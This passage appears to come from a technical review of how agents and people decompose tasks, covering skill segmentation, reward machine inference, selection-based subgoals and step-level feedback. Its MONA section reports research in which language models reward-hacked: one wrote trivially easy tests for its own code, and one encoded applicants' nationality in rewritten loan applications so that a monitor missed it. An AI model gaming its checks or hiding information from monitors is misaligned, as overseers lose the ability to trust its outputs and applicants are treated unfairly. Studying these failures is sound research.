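Harvey and colleagues tested their method on Minecraft and on Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling it, with 500 recordings for each task. They measured how much the learned segments overlapped with labels taken from game events, such as a change in the agent's inventory. On the task of making a stone pickaxe with the steps in a fixed order, the average overlap was 66%, compared with 45% and 30% for two earlier methods that were given more information. The earlier methods did better on the simplest task, collecting wood and stone twice each.

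Harvey and colleagues also counted how many different trees each method produced. For the stone pickaxe, the reference had one tree for all 500 recordings, their method had 36, and one of the earlier methods had a different tree for every recording. In the version of Minecraft with 44 skills, the reference had 293 trees and both methods had 500. They explain that Sequitur treats two sequences as different even if they differ only by a segmentation mistake.

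Harvey and colleagues made the reference trees by running their version of Sequitur on the game's labels, so matching them shows that the segmentation was accurate, but not that the expert used such a tree. The expert in Craftax was a search program, which may have contained no tree of this kind.

The trees were still useful for learning. Harvey and colleagues turned the skills and their combinations into options for a new agent, this time using recorded actions. On the wooden pickaxe task, the agent came close to the best possible reward within about 30,000 steps. An agent with the same skills but no combinations did worse, and an agent with only single actions failed. In Minecraft, the agent with the tree collected a log in about half its attempts, while agents with the reference skills always succeeded.

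### How people divide tasks

People also have to choose among many ways to divide a task. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) define the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest to discover good solutions to a set of tasks. To measure this, they calculate how probable those solutions would be if the agent picked its policies at random from those the hierarchy allows.

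A simplified example shows why the set of tasks matters. Suppose a solution includes a stretch of five moves, with four possible moves at each point. A random policy gets the stretch right with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. If the agent has an option for the stretch, the option's policy still has to be right, and the agent also has to choose the option over the four single moves. This succeeds with probability 1/1,024 × 1/5 = 1/5,120, so the option doesn't help with a single task. If two tasks share the stretch, an agent without options has to get it right twice, which has probability 1/1,048,576. An agent with the option needs one correct policy and two correct choices, which has probability 1/1,024 × 1/25 = 1/25,600, about 41 times higher.

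Solway and colleagues prove that the hierarchy with the highest probability also minimizes the geometric mean number of attempts needed and gives the shortest code for the solutions. When the tasks are to find the shortest path between any two places in a building with several rooms, the best subgoals are the doorways. An agent with options for reaching doorways learned faster than one without options, and an agent with options for reaching corners learned more slowly than either.

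They then ran four experiments to test whether undergraduates find these hierarchies. In one, forty participants prepared to make deliveries in a network of locations, and the researchers recorded which locations they chose. In another, participants judged whether a location lay on the shortest route between two others, and the researchers compared response times for bottlenecks, which connect separate parts of the network, with those for other locations. A third used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, where the best hierarchy has one region for each position of the largest disk. Solway and colleagues conclude that people seem to discover the best hierarchies spontaneously.

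Many theories predict that people will choose bottlenecks as subgoals, however, so this choice is weak evidence for any one theory. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, set out to distinguish between the theories. They propose that people choose subgoals that make planning easier. For example, someone walking from work to the post office may plan a route through a familiar café because each half is easier to work out. Their theory adds a plan's number of steps to the time needed to compute it, and the best set of subgoals gives the lowest average total over all the tasks a person might face.

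The best subgoals therefore depend on how the person plans. Breadth-first search checks places in order of distance from the start. On an open grid there are 2d(d + 1) + 1 squares within d steps, so finding a goal ten steps away can mean checking 221 squares. Planning to a halfway point and then to the goal means checking at most 2 × 61 = 122 squares. Both plans have ten steps and the same return, so the subgoal's only advantage is a shorter search. Correa and colleagues show that for a planner that wanders at random, a halfway point makes the search longer, because the planner could have reached the goal without passing through it.

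They compared their theory with four alternatives on 11,117 networks, then tested 806 people on 30 networks drawn at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment. Among the theories of what people ought to do, theirs fitted the responses best. A simpler rule, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest paths (betweenness centrality), fitted even better. Their theory explains why the rule works, since using such places usually reduces the computation needed for planning. But the result does not show that people calculate how much computation planning takes, because someone who just prefers central places would give similar answers.

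A preference for useful subgoals may not have to be built in. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks trained to find paths through graphs of states develop subgoal preferences like those of people. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* reports that the tasks and rewards people had met also influenced the hierarchies they formed, which could help or hinder them on new tasks.

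### The simplest hierarchy and the one in use

Preferring simplicity helps a designer choose a hierarchy, but it doesn't reveal which hierarchy an agent uses. Any rule that selects the simplest hierarchy based on recordings will give the same answer for the agent with three options and the agent with one skill, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

Recordings also don't change our prior odds between these two agents, so our confidence in the simplest hierarchy should depend on our reasons for holding that prior.

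How the agent was trained can be a good reason to expect a simple hierarchy. If training penalized every handover between skills, we should expect few unnecessary ones. Even then, training may not have found the simplest solution. Jiang and colleagues observed that one-action skills score badly on message length but that training had trouble moving away from them, so they required skills to last at least three steps in the grid world.

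With people, researchers can also look for evidence in brain activity. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 28 participants chose between two casinos and then played two of the four slot machines inside. They won 10 cents if their points reached the casino's target and lost 10 cents if not. The second machine could give fewer points than a participant expected while the total still reached the target, so a disappointing result from the machine could also be a successful one at the casino. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, tracked surprises at the two levels separately. This suggests that the participants were learning at both levels, as a hierarchical learner would. The experimenters had built those levels into the game, though, so the scans do not show how people would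 divide a task that had no built-in levels.

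## Assumptions about the structure of the task

If researchers assume that a decomposition has a particular form, they can sometimes prove how much an agent's behaviour reveals about it. The clearest such results concern reward machines.

### Reward machines

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses the example of an agent that patrols four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order. The rooms make up a 4 × 4 grid, and each move has a small chance of taking the agent to a neighbouring cell by mistake. Where the agent should go next depends on the rooms it has already visited as well as its current cell. From room B it should normally go on to C, but if it has already visited C and slipped back, it should head for D.

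A reward machine adds the memory that this task needs. It consists of:

- a finite set of stages, one of which is the starting stage
- a set of labels for places in the world, such as the names of the rooms
- a rule that gives the next stage for each combination of current stage and label
- a rule that gives the reward for each combination of current stage and label.

In the patrol task, the agent begins in stage 0. Reaching A takes it to stage 1, B then takes it to stage 2, C to stage 3, and D completes the round. If the agent's path has the labels A-A-A-B-C, it goes through stages 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, because only the first step in room A changes the stage. The agent's cell and stage are all it needs to choose its next action, so the patrol becomes an ordinary MDP with 16 × 4 = 64 states.

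*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* describes how an agent can also use the stages to split a problem into subproblems and learn those efficiently. In the key-and-coin world, a machine with stages for "nothing", "key only", "coin only" and "both" could replace the part of the state that records what the agent is carrying.

### Inferring the stages from behaviour

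Shehab and colleagues assume that an observer knows how the world works and which label each cell has, but sees neither the rewards nor the stages. The agent follows the maximum-entropy policy for its reward machine, so it takes every action with some positive probability. It chooses actions according to its cell s and its stage. The observer can only relate those choices to the cell and to σ, the sequence of labels so far. The two descriptions must agree:

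π(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, u(σ)),

where u(σ) is the stage that the machine reaches after σ. Even unlimited data would give the observer only the left-hand side, which Shehab and colleagues call the prefix tree policy.

Two reward machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same prefix tree policy. This equivalence divides the candidate reward machines into an invariance partition in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. If the machines have only one stage, the definition reduces to the usual one in IRL, where two rewards are equivalent if they lead to the same policy.

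The equation also lets the observer tell some stages apart. Suppose the agent reaches the same cell of room B after two different histories, and mostly heads for C after one and for D after the other. If both histories had led to the same stage, the agent would have had the same policy both times, so they must have led to different stages.

A program collects all such pairs of histories and uses a solver for logical constraints to find the smallest machine that keeps every pair apart, trying one stage, then two, and so on. Each candidate must have exactly one next stage for every combination of stage and label. Shehab and colleagues usually add a "non-stuttering" condition, which means that repeating a label never changes the stage again. This is reasonable if it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room. In the patrol task, the condition reduced the number of pairs from 168,341 to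 7,264 without changing the answer. Once the stages are known, ordinary IRL finds rewards that fit them, with the usual ambiguity about their values.

A machine that fits all short histories could still be wrong about a longer one. Shehab and colleagues prove that if the world has |S| states and the true machine has at most u stages, histories of length |S|u² are enough to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

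In the proof, the true machine and the learned one run side by side. At each moment there are |S| possible positions, at most u true stages and at most u learned stages, so there are at most |S|u² combinations. Any longer history must repeat a combination, and we can delete the loop between the two occurrences without changing where the history ends. So if the learned machine were wrong about a pair of long histories, it would also be wrong about a pair of short ones, and the program would already have rejected it.

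| Task | States | Length that the theorem requires | Length used | Stages allowed | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 4 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 144 | 9 | 4 | Only renamings of the true one |
| Stack three blocks in configurations a, b and c, in that order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 3 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
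| Stack them in a and then b, avoiding d | 60 | 960 | 8 | 4 | More than 1,000 |
| The same task | 60 | 540 | 8 | 3 | 1, up to renaming |

The starting stage of the patrol machine is fixed, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to name the other three. Six solutions therefore mean the behaviour determined everything except the names. Adding the hallway required longer histories, because the shortest way to reach stage 3 now has the labels A-H-B-H-C instead of A-B-C.

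The theorem depends on the upper limit on the number of stages. Data cannot confirm that this limit is high enough, because a further stage might begin only after the agent has completed a thousand rounds. If the limit is too low, data can show this, because no machine of that size will fit them. The theorem also depends on the maximum-entropy assumption, because an agent that always took the same route would never produce most of the histories that the program compares.

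The published version of *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) adds a robotic arm and data from experiments with mice. Nobody knows a mouse's true reward machine, so we can use the mouse data to check whether a learned machine predicts behaviour, but not whether it is correct.

The learned machine also describes the task, not the agent's options. Two agents with the same flat policy lead to the same machine even if their options differ, as the impossibility rule for behaviour-equivalent hierarchies requires. A designer could still derive options from the machine, for example by starting a new option whenever the stage changes. For the plan W-E-E-W-N, this gives W / E-E / W-N, the division into *fetch key*, *fetch coin* and *leave*. The designer's rule then determines which of the 16 cuts is used.

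### When the smallest machine is not the true one

In the block task with a forbidden configuration, d, a robot moves blocks between three piles. If it builds configuration a and then b without passing through d, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through d, it earns 0.2 and then nothing, whatever it does. The true machine has four stages: before a, between a and b, success, and failure.

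Once the robot has succeeded or failed, its reward no longer depends on its actions. It therefore moves completely at random in both stages, and the observer cannot tell them apart. More than 1,000 machines fit when four stages are allowed, partly because the random behaviour can be divided between two stages in many ways, but only one fits when three are allowed, up to renaming. The smallest machine that fits is therefore unique here, but it is not the true machine.

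The smaller machine has to merge success and failure into one stage, because it has only three stages and each of the robot's three recognisable behaviours (heading for a, heading for b, and moving at random) needs its own. The robot moves at random after both success and failure.

Its rewards can still explain why the robot avoids d. The discount factor is 0.9, so earning 1 at every step, starting with the step that reaches b, is worth 10. If a machine instead gives a single reward of 10 for reaching b, 0.2 for reaching d, and nothing afterwards, the robot's incentives are exactly the same as before. This calculation is new, but the change is an instance of potential shaping, with a potential of 10 in the success stage and 0 elsewhere. With the reward for success given all at once on reaching b, the two final stages have identical rewards as well as identical behaviour.

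The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only a policy-equivalent machine. But the smaller machine does not record whether the robot succeeded. An engineer who used it to monitor the robot could not tell a finished task from a failed one, or add a task that should begin only after success.

Observing the rewards would separate the two stages. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) also look for the smallest machine, but their agent observes its own rewards, and the machine has to reproduce them. In the block task, repeated rewards of 1 after b and 0 after d would require different stages. Xu and colleagues note that several machines can still encode the same rewards if they differ only on label sequences that the world never produces.

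They describe the preference for small machines as an application of Occam's razor and use it to prove that their agent eventually learns an optimal policy. In a simulated driving task with right-of-way rules, the agent learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while two agents without a reward machine still received almost no reward after two million. To help an agent learn an optimal policy, a machine only has to predict the rewards that the agent can encounter, so ambiguity about impossible sequences does not matter.

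When the observer sees only behaviour, the smallest machine that fits is the true one if every two stages lead to different behaviour in at least one state that the agent can reach in both. A machine that fits then cannot merge any of the true stages, so one with no extra stages can differ from the true machine only in the names of its stages and in transitions that never occur. The patrol task meets this condition because each stage has a different destination. Recordings alone cannot confirm that a task meets the condition, because two stages that always produce the same behaviour look like one.

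### Learning the labels as well

So far, the observer has known which cells belong to which room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption. The observer sees only which states the agent has visited and how it acts after each sequence of states, so the program has to find the labels and the reward machine together. Histories of length |S|u² are still enough.

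In the patrol task, the method found 36 solutions using histories of up to nine cells, one for each combination of six ways to name the stages and six ways to name the labels. All 36 assign the cells to the correct rooms. The method also succeeded when the rooms had irregular shapes, and in a warehouse where the agent carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. In the warehouse, it found 12 solutions, which differ only in naming.

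Without labels, many more histories count as different. At length nine, there were about 414 million pairs of histories with different behaviour, which took almost 25 gigabytes to store. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed a version that chooses which histories to examine. It starts with candidate machines that fit the shorter histories, then looks for a new pair of histories for which they give different predictions. Ideally, half the candidates predict that both histories lead to the same stage and half predict different stages. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, every candidate that predicted the same stage is wrong. If it acts the same way, the program can't eliminate any candidates, because different stages may produce the same behaviour.

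This method narrowed 1,152 candidates to the 36 correct ones in 29 of 30 trials, using histories of up to 13 cells. When the program chose pairs at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

The number of labels now matters in the same way as the number of stages. The 36 solutions come from allowing four labels. With a fifth, the program could divide one room into two areas that affect the stage in the same way, and the resulting machines would fit the behaviour equally well. The behaviour can show that four labels are enough, but the task designer may have intended five. The method also requires a finite set of states and exact knowledge of how the agent acts after each history. Shehab and colleagues describe it as a foundation rather than a complete practical solution.

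### Subgoals as selections

Qiu and colleagues treat subgoals as selections, which is a different kind of assumption because it concerns what causes what. In their example, a person at home either goes shopping and then drives to the park for a picnic, or looks up a film online and then gets tickets to see it. The shopping and driving bring about the picnic, whereas the weather influences people's actions without being changed by them.

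A selection variable filters what appears in the data, which can leave a statistical trace. Suppose we flip two coins many times but keep only the results where they match. The coins don't influence each other, yet in the results we keep, we can work out what one coin shows by looking at the other. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) gives a condition under which this kind of structure can be detected from observed data alone.

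Qiu and colleagues consider three ways in which a hidden variable could connect the agent's state with its action:

| Hidden variable | What causes what | State and action once we know the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder, such as the weather | The variable influences both | Independent |
| Intermediate step | The state influences the variable, which influences the action | Independent |
| Selection, such as a subgoal | The state and the action both influence the variable | Dependent |

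Their propositions turn this into tests:

- **Proposition 1.** If the state and the action are dependent once we know the hidden variable, then the variable is a selection.
- **Proposition 2.** The variable is a selection exactly when this is true and its current value also helps to predict the next action, even if we know its next value.
- **Proposition 3.** If the variable is a selection, it does not help to predict the next state once we know the current state and action. A confounder could still help, since the weather may influence the next state as well.

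They applied the tests to 100 simulated drives, 50 on each of two routes. A p-value is the probability of finding at least as strong a relation by chance if two things were independent. The p-value was 0.00 for the dependence in Proposition 1, and 0.0000001 for the additional dependence in Proposition 2, or 0.008 when they pooled the time steps. For the independence in Proposition 3, the p-values were 0.40 and 0.65, so they had no reason to reject it.

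They found the same pattern in sequences of colours modelled on those of Jiang and colleagues. But they generated the subgoals themselves and defined each action as the current state minus the subgoal. The state and subgoal together therefore determine the action, so Proposition 1 was almost certain to pass the test.

All three propositions rely on the list of possible structures. Qiu and colleagues also assume "faithfulness", meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because two influences happen to cancel. They show that the test of Proposition 1 still detects a selection if a confounder or an intermediate step is also present. But their list leaves out the possibility that the state directly influences the action.

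This omission matters because many agents work that way. A program with options computes each action from its current state and option. Its state and action are dependent even if we know the option, its option usually helps to predict the next action, and its next state depends only on its current state and action. Such a program would pass all three tests, although its option causes its actions rather than resulting from them.

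This objection is new. Qiu and colleagues exclude the direct influence by arguing that a policy describes an inference from states to actions rather than a causal relation. Recordings cannot settle the matter, but changing the program's option while it runs and checking whether its actions change would.

Qiu and colleagues also point out a parallel between selections and rewards. If the reward r for an action is never positive, we can define a variable that is true with probability exp(r) and keep only the paths on which it is true at every step. In a deterministic world, the probability of each remaining path is proportional to exp(r₁ + r₂ + …), so paths with higher total rewards are more common. An ordinary reward can therefore act as a selection and make state and action dependent, even in a task with no subgoals.

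### Where a subtask ends

Even if the tests correctly detect a subgoal, they do not determine where one subtask stops and the next begins. We can see this by applying them to repeated recordings of the plan W-E-E-W-N. The table shows two ways to cut the plan into three options.

| Position | Move | Option if the cut is W / E-E / W-N | Option if the cut is W-E / E-W / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | W | 1 | 1 |
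| Key's square | E | 2 | 1 |
| Junction | E | 2 | 2 |
| Coin's square | W | 3 | 2 |
| Junction | N | 3 | 3 |

With the cut W / E-E / W-N, the agent's move during option 3 depends on its position. The current option also helps to predict the next move, because if the next option is 3, the next move is W when the current option is 2 and N when it is 3. With the other cut, the move during option 1 depends on the position. The current option again helps to predict the next move, because if the next option is 2, the next move is E when the current option is 1 and W when it is 2. The position and the move determine the next position in both cases, so both cuts pass all three tests.

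If each segment counts as a separate option and we pool the steps, ten of the 16 cuts pass. The single skill fails because its option never changes, so it cannot predict anything. The cut W / E-E / W / N, which we selected earlier using landmarks, also fails. Each of its options has only one kind of move, so within an option the move doesn't depend on the position. An agent could still have these four options, but its behaviour would violate the faithfulness assumption.

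The tests do not determine the level of detail either. Qiu and colleagues describe walking to the door as part of travelling to New York, which could itself be part of a business trip. They prove that the test of Proposition 1 still works when subgoals are part of larger subgoals, so both "walk to the door" and "travel to New York" could pass.

Qiu and colleagues find the boundaries with a separate method, a form of non-negative matrix factorisation. It represents the recordings as a few patterns of states and actions, each up to L steps long, and a record of when each pattern starts. Penalties discourage similar patterns and large numbers of starts. Without the penalty on starts, the method could split a pattern into several smaller ones, which Qiu and colleagues say would contradict the intuition that subtasks should be sparse. The boundaries therefore depend on a preference for simplicity,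 as they do with compression.

They also depend on settings that the researchers choose. For the colour sequences, Qiu and colleagues set the number of patterns to three and their maximum length to three steps, which were the true values. Their method's boundaries had an F1 score of 0.99. Jiang and colleagues' method scored lower, but it worked with images and was not given the number of patterns. In the driving data, Qiu and colleagues' method divided each drive into three parts at the points where the two routes cross.

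The main test of usefulness was a simulated kitchen. In one experiment, the recordings showed two tasks:

- move the kettle, turn on the bottom burner, turn on the top burner, open the sliding cabinet
- open the microwave, turn on the bottom burner, turn on the top burner, open the hinged cabinet.

The agent then had to learn a new combination, such as the kettle, both burners and the hinged cabinet. Another experiment used recordings with four steps and a new task with five. Qiu and colleagues ran each method five times and plotted the learning curves. Their agent earned higher returns than agents trained with three earlier methods on both new four-step tasks, and they report that it could also handle the longer task.

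The learned patterns were useful, but this is weak evidence that they match the real subtasks. Fox and colleagues' method also helped an agent learn new tasks, even though most of the subtask boundaries it found were wrong. In the kitchen, the two recorded tasks contain six different steps, but Qiu and colleagues set the number of patterns to five, so the patterns cannot match the steps a person would name one-to-one.

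## Feedback on steps

A trainer who can see an agent's intermediate steps can give feedback before the final result. Outcome supervision scores only the result of an attempt, while process supervision also scores the steps that led to it. The return doesn't show how an agent divides a task, but process supervision may help a trainer choose between hierarchies with the same return, depending on where the step scores come from. A trainer can calculate them with a formula, estimate them from the results of other attempts, ask people to check each step for mistakes, or ask an overseer what the agent should do next.

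### Formulas that include the subgoal

Potential shaping scores steps with a formula, but its terms cancel along every path, so hierarchies with equal returns stay equal. A designer might try to avoid this by letting the potential depend on the active subgoal o as well as the state s. The score added for a step is then

γΦ(s′,o′) − Φ(s,o),

where o′ is the subgoal that will be active for the next step. The pair (s,o) has simply taken the place of the state, so the potentials in the middle of the path still cancel. If Φ = 0 at the end of the episode, the return changes by −Φ(s₀,o₀), where o₀ is the agent's first subgoal. If Φ has the same value in every starting state and for every subgoal the agent could start with, every return changes by the same amount and every tie remains. This extension to subgoals is new, as is the arithmetic below.

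Suppose the potential in the key-and-coin world is minus the number of moves left in the current option, so the agent is rewarded for approaching its subgoal. The table compares three ways of dividing the plan W-E-E-W-N.

| Cut | Potential at the start | Return if o′ is the next subgoal | Return if o′ is the old subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| W / E-E / W-N | −1 | 1.6561 | 4.9141 |
| W / E-E-W-N | −1 | 1.6561 | 5.2561 |
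| W-E-E-W-N | −5 | 5.6561 | 5.6561 |

With the correct formula, the two cuts that start with the same potential still tie. The single skill gets a higher return only because its first subgoal is further away, which amounts to a bonus for choosing that subgoal. In the last column, the designer mistakenly uses the old subgoal for both potentials even when the agent is about to switch, so the potentials no longer cancel at handovers and all three returns differ. The resulting ranking comes from that mistake and is unrelated to which cut is more useful. A designer who wants to reward particular subgoals can do so explicitly, as some trainers of delegating language models do.

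### Scores estimated from outcomes

*Math-Shepherd* and similar methods score steps without human labels. A model makes several attempts to finish a partial solution, and the results give a score for the latest step (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*). If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, for example, the step could get a score of 0.75.

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) reports that training with such scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH benchmark. Using the scores to choose among several finished solutions raised accuracy further, to 89.1% and 43.5%. These gains show that the scores help in finding correct answers, but not that they can be used to choose between two ways of reaching a correct answer.

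At the start of the key-and-coin task, going west or east gives a return of 0.6561 if the agent then continues optimally. The state's value is also 0.6561, so both moves have an advantage of zero. Every later move in the two five-move plans also has an advantage of zero. Trying the locked exit first has an advantage of about −0.066 because it wastes a move. With optimal continuations, the advantages therefore distinguish wasteful plans from the two best ones but do not rank those two.

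Real models make mistakes. Suppose a model goes west or east with equal probability. It then finishes the plan without wasting a move 90% of the time if it went west, but only 50% of the time if it went east. The rest of the time, it never gets out.

| First move | Return with optimal continuation | Advantage | Return with the imperfect model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.5905 | +0.1312 |
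| E | 0.6561 | 0 | 0.3281 | −0.1312 |

The imperfect model's scores are higher for fetching the key first because the model is better at finishing plans that begin that way. A different model could produce the opposite scores in the same world. An agent that picks each move by its advantage would go west, although nothing in the task makes that move better.

But if training adds up the advantages over the whole episode, the tie returns. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy, used as step rewards, lead to the same optimal policies as the original reward. In a deterministic world, the advantage of a move is

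A(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value of a state under the imperfect model. This is potential shaping with V as the potential. Along the key-first plan, the first move scores 0.1312 and the others add 0.0656. Along the coin-first plan, the first move scores −0.1312 and the others add 0.3281. Both plans total 0.1968. If moves have random outcomes, the formula holds on average.

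Jia and colleagues also prove that using Q, the expected return after a move, as a step reward can lead to a policy that is far from optimal. They list *Math-Shepherd* among the methods that rely on Q. In the key-and-coin world, an agent at the junction with both items would score 1 for leaving. Stepping back to the coin's square would score 0.81 and returning to the junction would score 0.9, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Repeating those two moves forever would earn a discounted total of about 8.53, so the agent would never leave. The theorem shows only that some tasks go wrong in this way, and *Math-Shepherd*'s results show that the approach can still work well in practice.

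For a language model, the text written so far is part of the state. Two correct plans for the same problem are different texts, and a model may be better at continuing one of them. Scores from its attempts can then rank the plans, but only by how well that model continues them.

### Labels for correct steps

People can instead read each step and mark it correct or incorrect. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) mentions two early studies of such feedback. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared step-by-step feedback with outcome feedback on mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) reported that step-by-step feedback could work better on harder mathematics.

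Suppose three students calculate 15 × 12. The first adds 15 × 10 = 150 and 15 × 2 = 30. The second adds 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 5 = 60. The third writes 15 × 10 = 160 and 15 × 2 = 20, but still gets 180 like the others because the two mistakes cancel. A score based only on the answer is the same for all three. Labelling each step as correct or incorrect exposes the third student's mistakes, but the first two solutions both get full marks, so the labels cannot be used to rank them.

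A program can sometimes check the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic word problems in which the dependencies between quantities are known exactly. Its program checks that a solution defines every quantity before using it, calculates it from the right inputs, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the requested quantity. When two quantities do not depend on each other, either can come first. The program also accepts unnecessary steps, so a valid solution can pass even if a shorter one exists.

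The checker's definition of correctness can still rule out some decompositions. In one of their examples, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. A solution that adds the manatees where it should add the glands gets the right number, but the checker rejects it. Most people would agree with that decision. A stricter rule, such as requiring solutions to follow a textbook's method, would make the labels partly reflect a preference between correct solutions.

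The way a trainer combines the labels can also break ties by accident. Someone could calculate 15 × 12 by starting with 15 and adding 15 eleven more times. If every correct step earns a point, this solution scores 11 and the solution with three steps scores 3. If a learned checker gives every correct step a 98% chance of being right and the trainer multiplies these chances, the long solution scores 0.80 and the short one 0.94. The two rules rank the solutions in opposite order even though the labels are the same.

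### An overseer's approval

An overseer can also say which correct step they prefer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study a training method based on this kind of judgement, although their aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose the action that maximises

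immediate reward + approval,

without counting any later rewards. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

In the key-and-coin world, every move except the last has an immediate reward of zero, so approval has to guide the agent to the exit. If the overseer gives an approval of 0.7 to going west and 0.6 to going east, the agent fetches the key first. If the overseer swaps these numbers, it fetches the coin first. Both plans have a return of 0.6561, so the ranking comes entirely from the overseer. An overseer who cared only about the return and could predict it perfectly would give both moves the same approval, and the tie would remain.

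An overseer can rank the 16 ways of cutting a plan by approval only if they can see the cuts. If they see only the moves, they can prefer a move west to a move east, but they can't tell whether the agent used three options or one skill. If the agent announces its subgoals, as Peng and colleagues' language-model agent does, the overseer can approve of those too.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded first for writing valid, correct tests and then for how many tests its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better, held-out tests. MONA used the same rewards for the same steps but did not credit the first step for making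 the second easier. The model's measured reward was then lower, but its code was better. This difference came from how training used the rewards, since the rewards themselves were the same.

Another experiment divided a loan decision into two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped mentioning nationality but described some applicants less favourably, which allowed it to use their nationality in the second step. A monitor that read the rewritten applications almost never objected. With MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to the decision.

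The problem came back when the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision. The agent could then earn approval for the first step by passing the nationality to that copy. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. *Math-Shepherd* does the opposite and scores a step by the results of continuing from it.

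Because MONA relies on the overseer's judgment, an agent trained with it will not learn a brilliant plan that the overseer fails to appreciate. The agent may also still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for present systems. Their experiments do not test choices between equally good decompositions, but they show that training can follow an overseer's view of the steps even when a different strategy earns a higher total reward, so it should also be able to follow that view when the rewards are equal.

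### What happens to written steps without feedback

Experiments with language models suggest that training on outcomes often doesn't produce sensible steps, which makes the choice between correct decompositions more important. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace, a record of intermediate steps. The traces in the training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models wrote.

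The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but swapped the traces between mazes, so each trace still looked like a search but described an unrelated maze. They trained models on two types of maze, one made with Wilson's algorithm, which produces no loops, and one with randomly placed walls. Afterwards, they trained the models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. The table shows results on new mazes of the type each model was trained on.

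| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among these | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

A model trained on Wilson mazes without traces found only 10% of the paths, so writing a trace helped even when it described another maze. GRPO made all four models more accurate, but it did not repair the swapped traces. In the model trained on random walls with correct traces, the share of valid traces fell by almost half while accuracy rose. Rewarding the outcome therefore did little to constrain the steps. A swapped trace describes a different task, so it isn't even an alternative way of dividing the original one.

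There are several reasons for caution. The checker rejects a whole trace for a single mistake, so an invalid trace from a model trained on correct ones may still be mostly right. The models are small and solve only one kind of puzzle, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered when most or all were, which the researchers take to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. A model can also do useful computation that its trace doesn't describe, so an invalid trace doesn't show that the model lacked a sensible procedure.

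Puduppully and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found less extreme results in a study of word problems. They trained small models on problems that needed up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. Some models learned from correct traces, some from traces of unrelated problems, and some from slightly scrambled traces. Always answering zero would have been right about 15% of the time.

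| Operations needed | Correct traces | Swapped traces | 10% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 100.0% | 81.7% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 98.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 83.9% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% | 60.1% |

Swapped traces were good enough for short problems but nearly useless for long ones, so the outcome distinguished them from correct traces once the tasks were hard enough. The outcome did not distinguish correct traces from slightly scrambled ones, even though no trace written by the model trained on scrambled data passed the checker. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers from the model trained on correct traces had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces looked right in format and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities.

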